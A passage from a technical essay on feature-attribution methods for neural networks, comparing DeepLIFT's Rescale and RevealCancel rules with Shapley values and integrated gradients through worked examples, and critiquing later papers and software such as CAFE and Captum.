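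| $\max(0,\ i_1 + i_2 - 3)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\max(0,\ i_1 + i_2 - i_3)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | 1, 1, −1 | 0.75, 0.75, −0.5 | 0.83, 0.83, −0.67 |
| $\max(0,\ \max(0,\ i_1 - i_2) - 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.25, −0.25 | 1.5, −0.5 |

The function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the two-unit network used earlier to introduce multipliers. On this network, RevealCancel closes a little over half of the gap between Rescale and the Shapley values. It matches the Shapley values exactly for the unit $\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$, because one input contributes positively and the other negatively. The remaining error comes from $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where both inputs contribute with the same sign.

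### Credit within a group

The rule treats inputs that push a unit in the same direction as one player and divides that player's credit among them in proportion to their terms. For $\max(0,\ i_1 + i_2 - 3)$ at $(3, 1)$, the sum goes from −3 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1. There is no negative part, so the multiplier is $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. But neither input produces any output alone, so the unit works like a logical AND, and the Shapley values are 0.5 each. The gap is larger for $\max(0,\ i_1 + i_2 - 30)$ at $(30, 1)$, where the rule gives 0.97 and 0.03 although the output again needs both inputs.

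This is the same kind of dependency that RevealCancel exposes in the minimum. The rule detects it only when the two inputs have opposite effects on the sum.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) splits a network's output into the effect that each input has alone and interaction effects, which appear only when all the inputs in a set are present together. It proves that each of the fourteen methods amounts to a way of distributing these effects among the inputs. The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members. RevealCancel gives half of an interaction between opposing inputs to the positive side and half to the negative side, then divides each half within its side. The two methods agree if there is one input on each side.

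In the unit $\max(0,\ i_1 + i_2 - i_3)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, $i_1$ and $i_2$ contribute positively and $i_3$ negatively. Alone, $i_1$ and $i_2$ each produce an output of 1, and $i_3$ produces 0. Together, $i_1$ and $i_3$ produce 0, so their interaction is $0 - 1 - 0 = -1$. The interaction of $i_2$ and $i_3$ is also −1. Together, $i_1$ and $i_2$ produce 2, so they have no interaction. All three produce 1, but the effects so far add up to $1 + 1 - 1 - 1 = 0$, so the three-way interaction is 1. The Shapley value of $i_3$ is half of each of its pairwise interactions plus a third of the three-way interaction, $-\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx -0.67$. RevealCancel assigns $i_3$ half of each of the three interactions, for a total of −0.5.

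Real units have far more than three inputs. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (*ISeeU*, 2019) used RevealCancel to explain a network that predicts whether patients will die in intensive care, from 22 features over 48 hours. They correctly describe the rule as computing the Shapley values of the positive and negative contributions at each nonlinear unit, but they also present the results for each feature and hour as approximate Shapley values. Even the smallest filters in their first layer cover three hours of 22 features, so RevealCancel puts a unit's 66 terms into only two groups. Within each group, it divides the contribution proportionally among the terms, as Rescale does.

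They did find their explanations reasonable. The network gave one 20-year-old patient a 58% risk of death, and the patient died. Abnormal scores on a coma scale had the largest positive contributions to this prediction, and the patient's age had a large negative one. But a clinically plausible ranking is weak evidence that the approximation is accurate, because Rescale might have ranked the same features at the top.

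### Chaining through several layers

Like the Rescale rule, RevealCancel can be exact at every unit and still give inexact contributions for the whole network. The function $\max(0,\ \max(0,\ i_1 - i_2) - 1)$ contains two ReLUs in a row. Each receives at most one positive and one negative contribution, so RevealCancel gives the correct Shapley values at both. At $(3, 1)$, with reference $(0, 0)$, the inner unit's output rises by 2, and the rule assigns 2.5 of this to $i_1$ and −0.5 to $i_2$. The outer unit's sum rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The chain rule therefore gives contributions of 1.25 and −0.25, while the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5.

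The Shapley calculation also uses the case in which $i_1$ is present and $i_2$ is not. The inner unit then rises by 3 and the outer unit's output by 2, so the outer unit passes on two thirds of the change instead of half. Including this case gives the Shapley values of 1.5 and −0.5.

The Rescale rule gives exactly these values because its errors in the two steps cancel out here. RevealCancel is therefore not always the better approximation, even though it is better at the inner unit, where Rescale assigns 3 and −1 instead of 2.5 and −0.5. How often such errors cancel in large networks is an empirical question that an argument about single units can't settle.

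If a network has a single layer of nonlinear units and its output is a weighted sum of them, chaining adds no error, because the output's Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the units' Shapley values. The only error comes from dividing contributions within the positive and negative groups.

### Smooth at one unit, but not through several

RevealCancel removes the jump that remained under the Rescale rule. In the earlier example, $\max(0,\ i_1 - i_2)$ with $i_1 = 5$, Rescale's scores jumped to zero as $i_2$ passed 5. RevealCancel gives $(2.55, -2.45)$ at $i_2 = 4.9$ and $(2.5, -2.5)$ at $i_2 = 5.1$. Its scores change continuously for any unit that takes the network's inputs directly and has a continuous function with bounded slope. This is because the positive and negative parts of the sum change continuously, and an input that changes sign has a score of zero when it moves from one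 part to the other.

A hidden neuron can change groups in the same way, and its own score also passes through zero. But the scores of the neurons behind it need not, because they depend on its multiplier and on its two parts, which may be large even when they cancel. The following calculation, which is not from the DeepLIFT paper, shows the effect:

$$h = \max(0,\ 10 + i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = \max(0,\ h - i_3 - 9).$$

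The reference is zero for all three inputs, so $h = 10$ and $y = 1$ there. At $i_1 = 5$, $i_3 = 4$ and $i_2$ close to 5, the output is 0. The unit $h$ is on in every case the rule uses, so its positive and negative parts are 5 and $-i_2$.

At $i_2 = 4.9$, $h$ has risen by 0.1 and belongs to the positive group of $y$. That group's multiplier is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, because an increase of 0.1 in the sum raises the output by 0.1 when $i_3$ is absent and by nothing when it is present. At $i_2 = 5.1$, $h$ has fallen by 0.1 and joins $i_3$ in the negative group, whose multiplier is $1/4.1 \approx 0.24$. The scores are

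| $i_2$ | Output | Score of $i_1$ | Score of $i_2$ | Score of $i_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0 | 2.50 | −2.45 | −1.05 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.24 | −0.98 |

The scores in both rows add up to the change of −1, and the output is the same in both. But the scores of the first two inputs halve from one row to the other, and moving the two values of $i_2$ closer to 5 doesn't shrink this jump. The Rescale scores change smoothly here, with the score for $i_1$ going from 1.28 to 1.22.

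Jumps of this kind may be common, because a ReLU that is off in both forward passes has a difference-from-reference of exactly zero. If the positive and negative parts of that difference cancel, the half-weight convention gives the ReLU the average of the next sum's two multipliers. As soon as the ReLU switches on, it gets one of them in full, and its inputs' scores jump unless the two multipliers are equal.

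### When the cancelled inputs are noise

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a case where Rescale may be preferable to RevealCancel, a ReLU with a threshold that responds only when its summed input has risen by at least $b$. If a smaller rise merely indicates noise, the positive and negative parts should both get a score of zero, as they do under Rescale. RevealCancel may give them non-zero scores because it considers each part in the absence of the other.

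Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\ x - 5)$ with a reference sum of 0, and some inputs raise the sum by 7 while others lower it by 6. The sum is 1, which is below the threshold, so the output is 0 for both the input and the reference. The positive inputs alone would have produced an output of 2, so RevealCancel assigns 1 to them and −1 to the negative inputs. In a network that scans DNA for short motifs, a unit like this one is applied at every position of the sequence. Most positions contain no motif, only letters that partly match one by chance, and each of these positions could add a pair of cancelling scores to the explanation. This is why Shrikumar and colleagues used Rescale in the convolutional layers of one of their DNA networks and RevealCancel in the layer after them.

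The argument is sensible, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show when it applies. The minimum network at $(1, 3)$ also has a ReLU that stays off in both passes while its positive and negative parts cancel, and there the rule is supposed to reveal the cancelled parts. The difference is the unit's role in the network, which DeepLIFT users have to judge layer by layer, usually by assuming that early layers detect patterns and later layers combine them.

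### Later work on inputs that cancel

Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, set out to define cancellation precisely and to measure how well attribution methods report it. Their running example is a unit that raises the predicted risk of a heart attack if a patient has chest pain ($x_1$), unless the pain gets worse with breathing and movement ($x_2$), which makes a cardiac cause less likely:

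$$y = \max(0,\ 0.9\,x_1 - x_2).$$

With both symptoms present, the output is 0, and gradient-based methods give both symptoms a score of zero. Dejl and colleagues say that one set of inputs counteracts another if adding the first set at least partly reverses the effect of the second. Here $x_1$ alone raises the output by 0.9, and adding $x_2$ lowers it by 0.9. The size of the conflict is the smaller of the two effects, which is also 0.9.

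A method underreports a conflict if it gives a counteracted input a score smaller than the size of the conflict, or if it does not give the opposing inputs scores with opposite signs. It hides the conflict if the counteracted input's score is zero. A method is locally conflict-aware if it neither underreports nor hides a conflict at any single unit.

RevealCancel fails this test because, in the example, it gives 0.45 to chest pain and −0.45 to the second symptom, only half the size of the conflict. Dejl and colleagues treat this as a limitation, but 0.45 and −0.45 are also the Baseline Shapley values of this unit, so the exact Shapley value would fail the test too. The disagreement is about whether a score should mean an input's average effect over all orders or the effect it would have had if nothing had opposed it.

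Their method, CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), leaves this choice to the user through a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. At $c = 0$ it ignores cancelled effects, and at $c = 1$ it counts them in full, which gives 0.9 and −0.9 in the example. They prove that CAFE with $c = 1$ and a zero reference is locally conflict-aware for networks of ReLU layers. For this unit, $c = 0.5$ gives the same scores as RevealCancel. The methods differ in deeper networks because CAFE carries positive and negative effects separately through every layer, while RevealCancel nets them within each neuron before it sorts the neurons into groups.

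Dejl and colleagues do credit RevealCancel with avoiding excessively large scores, one advantage over most other methods, including Rescale. Suppose that some inputs to a sigmoid raise its sum by 50 from a reference of 0, and others lower it by 49. The output goes from 0.5 to 0.73. Rescale multiplies both parts by the average slope of 0.23, which gives scores of 11.6 and −11.3, although a sigmoid's output cannot change by more than 1. RevealCancel uses only outputs that the sigmoid can produce, and its scores are 0.62 and −0.38.

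Dejl and colleagues built networks whose workings they knew and tested the methods on generated data in which each numerical input came with an on-off input that could cancel its effect. With two such pairs and a 30% chance of cancellation, the typical error of the scores was 3.31 for each of Rescale, gradient × input and integrated gradients, 1.59 for Shapley values estimated by sampling, and 0.00 for CAFE with $c = 1$. In networks trained on the same kind of data, the errors were 3.19 for Rescale, 1.59 for the sampled Shapley values and 0.35 for CAFE.

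The result confirms that Rescale misses cancelled inputs. The comparison between CAFE and the Shapley values is less informative. The Shapley error is about half of Rescale's in every configuration, as expected if the "correct" scores counted cancelled effects in full and the Shapley values counted half of them. Dejl and colleagues didn't test RevealCancel, but its results would probably have been close to those of the Shapley values, since it also counts half of the cancelled effect in the simplest case.

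RevealCancel was compared with gradient-based and sampling methods on one example from a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. One hidden unit raises the predicted risk for patients with low blood oxygen, but old age and a planned admission counteract this. The effect of age makes clinical sense, because elderly patients can have lower normal oxygen levels. For one patient with low oxygen, age and planned admission had switched the unit off, and almost all the gradient-based methods gave oxygen a score of zero. RevealCancel and the sampling methods recovered part of its effect.

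It is hard to say how common such cases are. Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of units in ordinary networks trained on seven tabular datasets were inactive although their inputs were not zero, as were 30% of units in transformers trained on the same data. But this count includes units that are inactive because every input pushes them down, where nothing cancels, and it leaves out active units in which some of the inputs cancel. If Shrikumar and colleagues are right about thresholds, many of the cancellations it does include are also noise.

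Dejl and colleagues also perturbed inputs from the same seven datasets and measured how badly the scores predicted the change in the network's output. On home-equity credit data, where 80% of the units were inactive with non-zero inputs, the error for small perturbations was 13.81 for Rescale, 12.39 for sampled Shapley values and 11.89 for CAFE with $c = 0.5$. On a dataset about reoffending, the errors were 12.01 for Rescale and 11.94 for CAFE, and on German credit data they were equal. Setting $c = 0.5$ generally gave the most faithful scores on real data. This indirectly supports counting about half of a cancelled effect, as RevealCancel does, but this comparison, too, left out RevealCancel.

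## How DeepLIFT differs from integrated gradients

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both divide the output's difference-from-reference among the inputs. Integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network, while DeepLIFT's Rescale rule averages each unit's slope separately, so the two give the same scores for a single unit but usually different scores in deeper networks.

### One layer of nonlinear units

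Take a unit $y = f(z)$ that receives the weighted sum $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. As the inputs move along the straight line, the sum moves steadily from $z^0$ to $z$, so at the fraction $\alpha$ of the way it equals $z^0 + \alpha \Delta z$. The gradient with respect to $x_i$ at that point is $w_i f'(z^0 + \alpha \Delta z)$, and the integrated-gradients score is

$$\Delta x_i \int_0^1 w_i\, f'(z^0 + \alpha\, \Delta z)\, d\alpha = w_i\, \Delta x_i\, \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{\Delta z}.$$

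The right-hand side is the Rescale score. The derivation uses only the fact that integrating a derivative gives the change in the function, so it covers sigmoid and tanh units as well as ReLUs. If $\Delta z$ is zero, the sum stays constant along the line and both methods use the ordinary derivative.

Both methods also add up scores across a weighted sum of units, so they agree exactly for every network with one layer of nonlinear units and a weighted sum as its output, even if some inputs connect directly to the output. The network $y = 2h_1 - h_2$ used earlier to introduce multipliers is one example. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, $h_1$ is on for the last two thirds and $h_2$ is on throughout. Integrated gradients gives $2 \times (2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} - 1) = \tfrac{2}{3}$ to $x_1$ and $2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 = \tfrac{7}{3}$ to $x_2$, the same scores as Rescale.

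In such networks, integrated gradients has the same faults as the Rescale rule, including uneven credit for $\max(0,\ i_1 + i_2 - 30)$ at $(30, 1)$ and a jump in the scores for $\max(0,\ i_1 - i_2)$ when the reference is all zeros.

### Two layers of nonlinear units

The methods can diverge once one nonlinear unit feeds another. Consider

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ p - q), \qquad p = \max(0,\ x_1 - 1), \qquad q = \max(0,\ x_2)$$

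at the input $(3, 1)$ with a reference of zeros. Along the straight line the inputs are $3\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and the units take these values:

| $\alpha$ | $p$ | $q$ | $p - q$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output stays at zero for the first half of the line. In the second half the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so integrated gradients gives scores of $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$ and $-1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.5$.

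Rescale uses only the values at the two ends of the line. The sum inside $p$ goes from −1 to 2 and $p$ goes from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Both $p - q$ and the output go from 0 to 1, so that multiplier is 1. The scores are $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 2$ for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

Part of the gap arises because the outer unit's sum dips below zero before it rises, and while it is negative, changes in $p$ and $q$ do not affect the output. Rescale treats the unit as if it had been active all the way from 0 to 1.

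The rest comes from multiplying averages. Wherever the outer unit is on, $p$ is on too, so their slopes vary together and the average of their product is not the product of their averages. Even if Rescale used the outer unit's true average slope along the line, $\tfrac{1}{2}$, it would give $x_1$ a multiplier of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$ and a score of 1 instead of 1.5. The ordinary chain rule avoids both problems because it evaluates every slope at the same point.

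The example bears out the objection of Sundararajan and colleagues to DeepLIFT's chain rule, but the inequality that they print to support it is wrong. In the notation of differences-from-reference it is

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g} \neq \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g},$$

and here $\Delta h$ cancels, so the two sides are equal unless a denominator is zero. The rule fails only when a unit's change has to be shared among several inputs, as in $F$.

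### Three networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues require every attribution method to be implementation invariant. Integrated gradients has this property because it uses only the gradients of the function that the network computes.

Their counterexample to DeepLIFT, in an appendix, pairs $F$ with a network that applies the threshold later:

$$G(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)).$$

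If $x_1$ is at least 1, then $\max(0, x_1) - 1$ and $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ are equal, so the outputs are too. If $x_1$ is below 1, the outer sum is negative in $G$ and at most zero in $F$, so both outputs are zero.

At $(3, 1)$ the inner units of $G$ pass their inputs on unchanged, and the input to its outer unit rises steadily from −1 to 1. Rescale gives the outer unit a multiplier of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, the same as those from integrated gradients. DeepLIFT's scores for $F$ were 2 and −1. This matches the appendix, which reports that DeepLIFT's scores differ between the two networks while integrated gradients' scores are the same.

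Sundararajan and colleagues used the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, which has only the Rescale rule. The following hand calculation for RevealCancel isn't in their paper. In $G$, the outer unit starts from −1 and has a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −1. In $F$, it starts from 0 and has a positive part of 2 and a negative part of −1. In both networks, the unit outputs 0 with neither part, 2 with only the positive part, 0 with only the negative part and 1 with both. RevealCancel therefore assigns 1.5 to the positive part and −0.5 to the negative part in both networks.

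A single pair proves nothing general, and another way of writing the same function breaks the agreement:

$$H(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ \max(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)) - 1).$$

For positive inputs this is the chain of two ReLUs on which RevealCancel missed the Shapley values earlier. The scores at $(3, 1)$ are:

| Network | Integrated gradients | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$, threshold on $x_1$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
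| $G$, threshold on the difference | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| $H$, threshold in a later layer | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.25, −0.25 |

Neither DeepLIFT rule is implementation invariant, and the two rules fail on different networks. Invariance alone is easy to achieve. Gradient × input gives 3 and −1 for all three networks, but these scores add up to 2, while the output changed by only 1.

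Because of this failure, DeepLIFT can also give nonzero scores to inputs that have no effect on the output. If $G$ and $F$ are connected to one output unit with weights 1 and −1, the output $G - F$ is zero for every input, so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ affects it. The Linear rule subtracts the two sets of scores, and Rescale gives $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ to $x_1$ and $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ to $x_2$. These scores add up to zero, so summation-to-delta holds. With $G - H$, RevealCancel gives 0.25 to $x_1$ and −0.25 to $x_2$.

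DeepLIFT also violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), the requirement that an input must get a score of zero if the function does not depend on it. They cite a theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), completeness and linearity (if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs). DeepLIFT satisfies completeness and linearity but not the other two.

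### When dependence on structure is a fault

A network may have more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so different parameter settings can produce the same function. The random starting weights may affect which setting training reaches, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance because they find it undesirable for explanations to differ for such a reason. This argument is convincing when the question is about the function. If a bank replaces its credit model with another that makes identical predictions, a rejected applicant should not receive a different explanation.

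It is less clear how often the problem arises. The simplest ways to get two networks that compute the same function leave DeepLIFT's scores unchanged. These include reordering a layer's units, and multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 while dividing its outgoing weights by 10, because the factors cancel along every route. $F$ and $G$ differ more substantially, and Sundararajan and colleagues constructed them by hand. Two networks trained from different starting weights usually compute similar but not identical functions, so integrated gradients can give them different scores too.

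A user who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output may also want the scores to depend somewhat on the network's structure. In $F$ the threshold applies only to $x_1$. The first input adds 2 to the last unit and the second subtracts 1, matching the Rescale scores of 2 and −1. In $G$ the threshold applies to the difference, so it reduces the effect of both inputs.

But input scores are a poor source of this information. Rescale gives the same scores for $G$ and $H$ even though their layers differ, and a user can't tell from the scores alone whether they reflect the function or the network's structure. For $G - F$, the scores of −0.5 and 0.5 correctly indicate that two parts of the network share credit differently, but they are wrong about which inputs changed the output.

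Scores for hidden units suit this purpose better, because a question about a hidden unit is always about one particular network. DeepLIFT produces them in the same backward pass that scores the inputs. Integrated gradients has a counterpart, conductance, which measures how much of the output change passes through each unit along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a layer's conductances also add up to the whole output change. An interest in the network's structure is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer DeepLIFT.

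### Speed, and the points along the line

DeepLIFT's practical advantage is that it needs only one backward pass. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking whether the scores add up to the change in output and adding steps if they don't. DeepLIFT has no step count to choose, and its scores add up exactly apart from rounding.

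Ancona and colleagues recommend Rescale as a fast approximation of integrated gradients, because the two methods' scores behaved very similarly in most of their experiments. But if Rescale is an estimate of integrated gradients, its scores for $F$ are errors, and arguments about useful structure don't justify them. RevealCancel is meant to approximate the Shapley values instead, so a difference between its scores and those of integrated gradients is not necessarily an error in either method.

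DeepLIFT also avoids a problem with the intermediate inputs that integrated gradients uses. Between a black image and a photograph, these inputs are dimmed copies of the photograph, and those near the black end may be unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey note that training doesn't constrain the network's gradients there, yet integrated gradients includes them in its average. Rescale runs the network only on the reference and the actual input. It averages each unit's slope between two known sums, and that slope is known everywhere.

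### The minimum of two inputs

Integrated gradients satisfies both implementation invariance and completeness, but it gives the smaller of two inputs all the credit for their minimum, so these properties don't guarantee a sensible division of credit. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method's result with the Shapley value's equal split and write that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

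That concession also limits their argument for the straight-line path. They prove that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats symmetric inputs alike. Two inputs are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output, and treating them alike means giving them equal scores whenever they have equal values and equal reference values. But the theorem covers only methods that use a single path. Some methods that average over several paths also treat symmetric inputs alike, including the Shapley value.

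The guarantee has a gap when the inputs are equal. The straight line from zero to $(1, 1)$ contains only points where $x_1 = x_2$, and the minimum has no gradient there. Software computes one anyway, usually by treating a ReLU's slope at exactly zero as 0. If the network is $x_1 - \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$, the computed gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. If it is the equivalent $x_2 - \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$, $x_2$ gets all the credit. Integrated gradients as implemented is therefore neither symmetric nor implementation invariant at this input. Rescale has the same problem because it falls back on the same slope, but RevealCancel gives each input 0.5 in both networks.

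The condition is narrow because the line has to run along a kink instead of crossing it. But exact ties are not rare in data with binary features.

### The division of interactions

Deng and colleagues explain the relation between the methods with a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of products of the inputs' differences from the reference. For a unit with two inputs, let $d_1 = w_1 \Delta x_1$ and $d_2 = w_2 \Delta x_2$ be their terms in the weighted sum. The third-order part of the expansion is

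$$\frac{f'''(z^0)}{6}(d_1 + d_2)^3 = \frac{f'''(z^0)}{6}\big(d_1^3 + 3 d_1^2 d_2 + 3 d_1 d_2^2 + d_2^3\big).$$

The product $d_1^3$ belongs entirely to the first input, and the products that contain both $d_1$ and $d_2$ are interactions.

Deng and colleagues prove that integrated gradients shares each product according to the exponents. The first input gets two thirds of $3 d_1^2 d_2$ and one third of $3 d_1 d_2^2$. Its total inside the bracket is

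$$d_1^3 + 2 d_1^2 d_2 + d_1 d_2^2 = d_1 (d_1 + d_2)^2,$$

which is the fraction $d_1/(d_1 + d_2)$ of the whole. The same happens at every order, so sharing by exponents amounts to sharing in proportion to the terms, as Rescale does. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* states this as a theorem about single layers, and the derivation for one unit above reaches the same result without a Taylor expansion.

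RevealCancel, which splits interactions between opposing inputs half and half, shares by exponents only within each side. Suppose that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are positive and $d_3$ is negative. The methods divide the product $d_1^2 d_2 d_3$ as follows:

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Rescale | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| RevealCancel | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

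Under RevealCancel, an input that alone opposes the others gets half of each interaction with them, however many there are. The resulting shares differ from the Rescale shares but are not always closer to the Shapley shares, since the second input's share falls from 1/4 to 1/6.

A ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, so Deng and colleagues use the softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, to analyze ReLU networks. Their numerical check covers seven methods, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value, on polynomials and on a network with sigmoid units. They leave out DeepLIFT and the other methods that pass scores back layer by layer, because the theorems for those methods mainly describe a single step.

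That restriction matters for their verdict. They judge a method by whether it accounts for nearly all the terms of the expansion, divides each effect only among the inputs involved, and allocates every effect in full. Rescale, integrated gradients and the Shapley value pass all three tests. Rescale does not pass for whole networks. $G - F$ is always zero, so it has no effects to share, yet Rescale gives both inputs non-zero scores.

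### The claim that the two methods coincide

Sarpong and Commey state that Rescale and integrated gradients give the same scores in the limit of small changes to the input, provided the network uses a single fixed reference and consists only of weighted sums and monotone nonlinear functions that each take one input. Skip connections and concatenations are excluded. They attribute this result to Ancona and colleagues, who describe Rescale as an approximation of integrated gradients, but whose paper contains no such limit theorem.

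The claim is true, and for ReLU networks one can prove that Rescale and integrated gradients agree exactly when the input is close enough to the reference. At that distance, a ReLU whose reference sum is not zero cannot switch, and a ReLU whose reference sum is exactly zero has a sum that keeps the same sign along the entire line from the reference to the input. Every slope is therefore constant along the line. With smooth units such as sigmoids, the gap between the two scores shrinks with the cube of the distance from the reference.

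But the conditions on the architecture do little to determine whether the two methods agree. $F$ meets all of them, yet the methods disagree at $(3, 1)$. The network for the minimum has a skip connection from $i_1$ straight to the output, yet the methods agree on it for every input. Agreement depends on the size of the change from the reference, and it can end abruptly. With a reference of zeros, both methods give both inputs of $F$ a score of zero as long as $x_1$ is at most 1. At $(1.2, 0.1)$, Rescale gives 0.2 and −0.1, while integrated gradients gives about 0.11 and −0.01.

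The limit is also of little use, because near the reference, multiplying the gradient by the difference-from-reference gives nearly the same scores. Users need DeepLIFT or integrated gradients only further from the reference, where the gradient can mislead.

Sarpong and Commey's summary tables also overstate the properties of both methods. One table lists Rescale as implementation invariant, which $F$ and $G$ contradict, while another makes this conditional. The tables list DeepLIFT as satisfying Sensitivity(b), but $G - F$ is a counterexample. They also list both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as continuous, although the scores of both jump for the single unit $\max(0,\ i_1 - i_2)$ when the reference is zero.

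## Max-pooling, products, output layers and software

The rules so far cover weighted sums and functions of one input. Many networks also take the largest of a group of values or multiply two neurons together. DeepLIFT needs a multiplier for each of these operations, and the multiplier used differs between versions of the method and between software packages.

### Taking the largest value

A max-pooling layer shrinks an image or a sequence by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The gradient of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the rest. This gradient also works as DeepLIFT's multiplier if the reference has the same value everywhere in the window, because the maximum then changes by as much as the largest input does.

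The gradient fails when the reference values differ. Suppose a window of two inputs is $(0, 5)$ on the reference and $(3, 1)$ on the actual input. The maximum falls from 5 to 3, a change of −2, but the gradient gives the first input a score of $1 \times 3 = 3$ and the second a score of 0.

In the preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues restore the sum by giving the largest input the multiplier $\Delta y / \Delta x$. The first input then scores −2. The total is right, but the score should go to the second input, because the maximum fell only when that input dropped from 5 to 1, while the first input rose. The multiplier is also undefined when the largest input hasn't changed, as with a reference of $(3, 5)$, because $\Delta x$ is zero. If two inputs tie for the largest value, each gets the whole change and the total is twice what it should be. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues listed the best way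 to pass credit through a maximum, "beyond simply using the gradients", as an open question.

Captum's source code has a better rule, which compares the maximum in the actual pass with the maximum in the reference pass. If the maximum rose, the input that is largest in the actual pass gets the whole change. If it fell, the input that was largest in the reference pass gets the whole change. The chosen input always moves in the same direction as the maximum and at least as far, so dividing by its change is safe.

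The preprint has another rule for maxout units, which compute several weighted sums of the same inputs and output the largest. The rule follows the straight line from the reference to the actual inputs and splits it into segments, one for each stretch where the same sum is in the lead. The multiplier of input $i$ is its average weight over the segments,

$$m_i = \sum_s l(s)\, w_i(s),$$

where $l(s)$ is the fraction of the line in segment $s$ and $w_i(s)$ is the input's weight in the leading sum. Take $y = \max(x_1,\ 3x_2 - 2)$ at $(2, 2)$ with a reference of zeros. The first sum leads for the first half of the line and the second sum for the rest, so the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5. The scores are 1 and 3, and they add up to the output's change from 0 to 4. This is the integrated-gradients calculation for a single unit, solved exactly.

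A maximum is a maxout unit in which each sum contains just one input, so the maxout rule also applies to pooling. For the window above, worked out by hand, the possible scores are:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Preprint, max rule | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Captum, max-pooling | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Preprint, maxout rule | 0.86 | −2.86 | −2 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1 | −3 | −2 |

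The preprint's two rules give different scores for the same operation. The maxout rule comes much closer to the Shapley values, but it requires the software to find every point where a different input becomes the largest. Captum's scores also vary. For a function that compares two arrays element by element, it uses the Shapley values of the two inputs, so the same maximum scores $(0, -2)$ or $(1, -3)$, depending on which PyTorch function the programmer called.

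### Multiplying two neurons

Products of neurons occur in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that multiplies its stored values by gates between 0 and 1, and in the attention layers of transformers. Ancona and colleagues use this function to show that DeepLIFT can violate summation-to-delta:

$$h = \max(0,\ x_1 - 1) \cdot \max(0,\ x_2).$$

With a reference of zeros and the input $(3, 1)$, the values are:

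| Neuron | On the reference $(0,0)$ | On the input $(3,1)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = \max(0, x_1 - 1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $b = \max(0, x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h = a \cdot b$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The modified-gradient form of the Rescale rule replaces the slopes of the ReLUs, here with $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and 1, but keeps the product's ordinary derivatives, which are $b = 1$ with respect to $a$ and $a = 2$ with respect to $b$. The scores are $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 2$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$ for $x_2$. They sum to 4, although the output changed by only 2.

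The cause is the part of the change that needs both factors. With reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, the product changes by

$$\Delta h = b^0\, \Delta a + a^0\, \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b.$$

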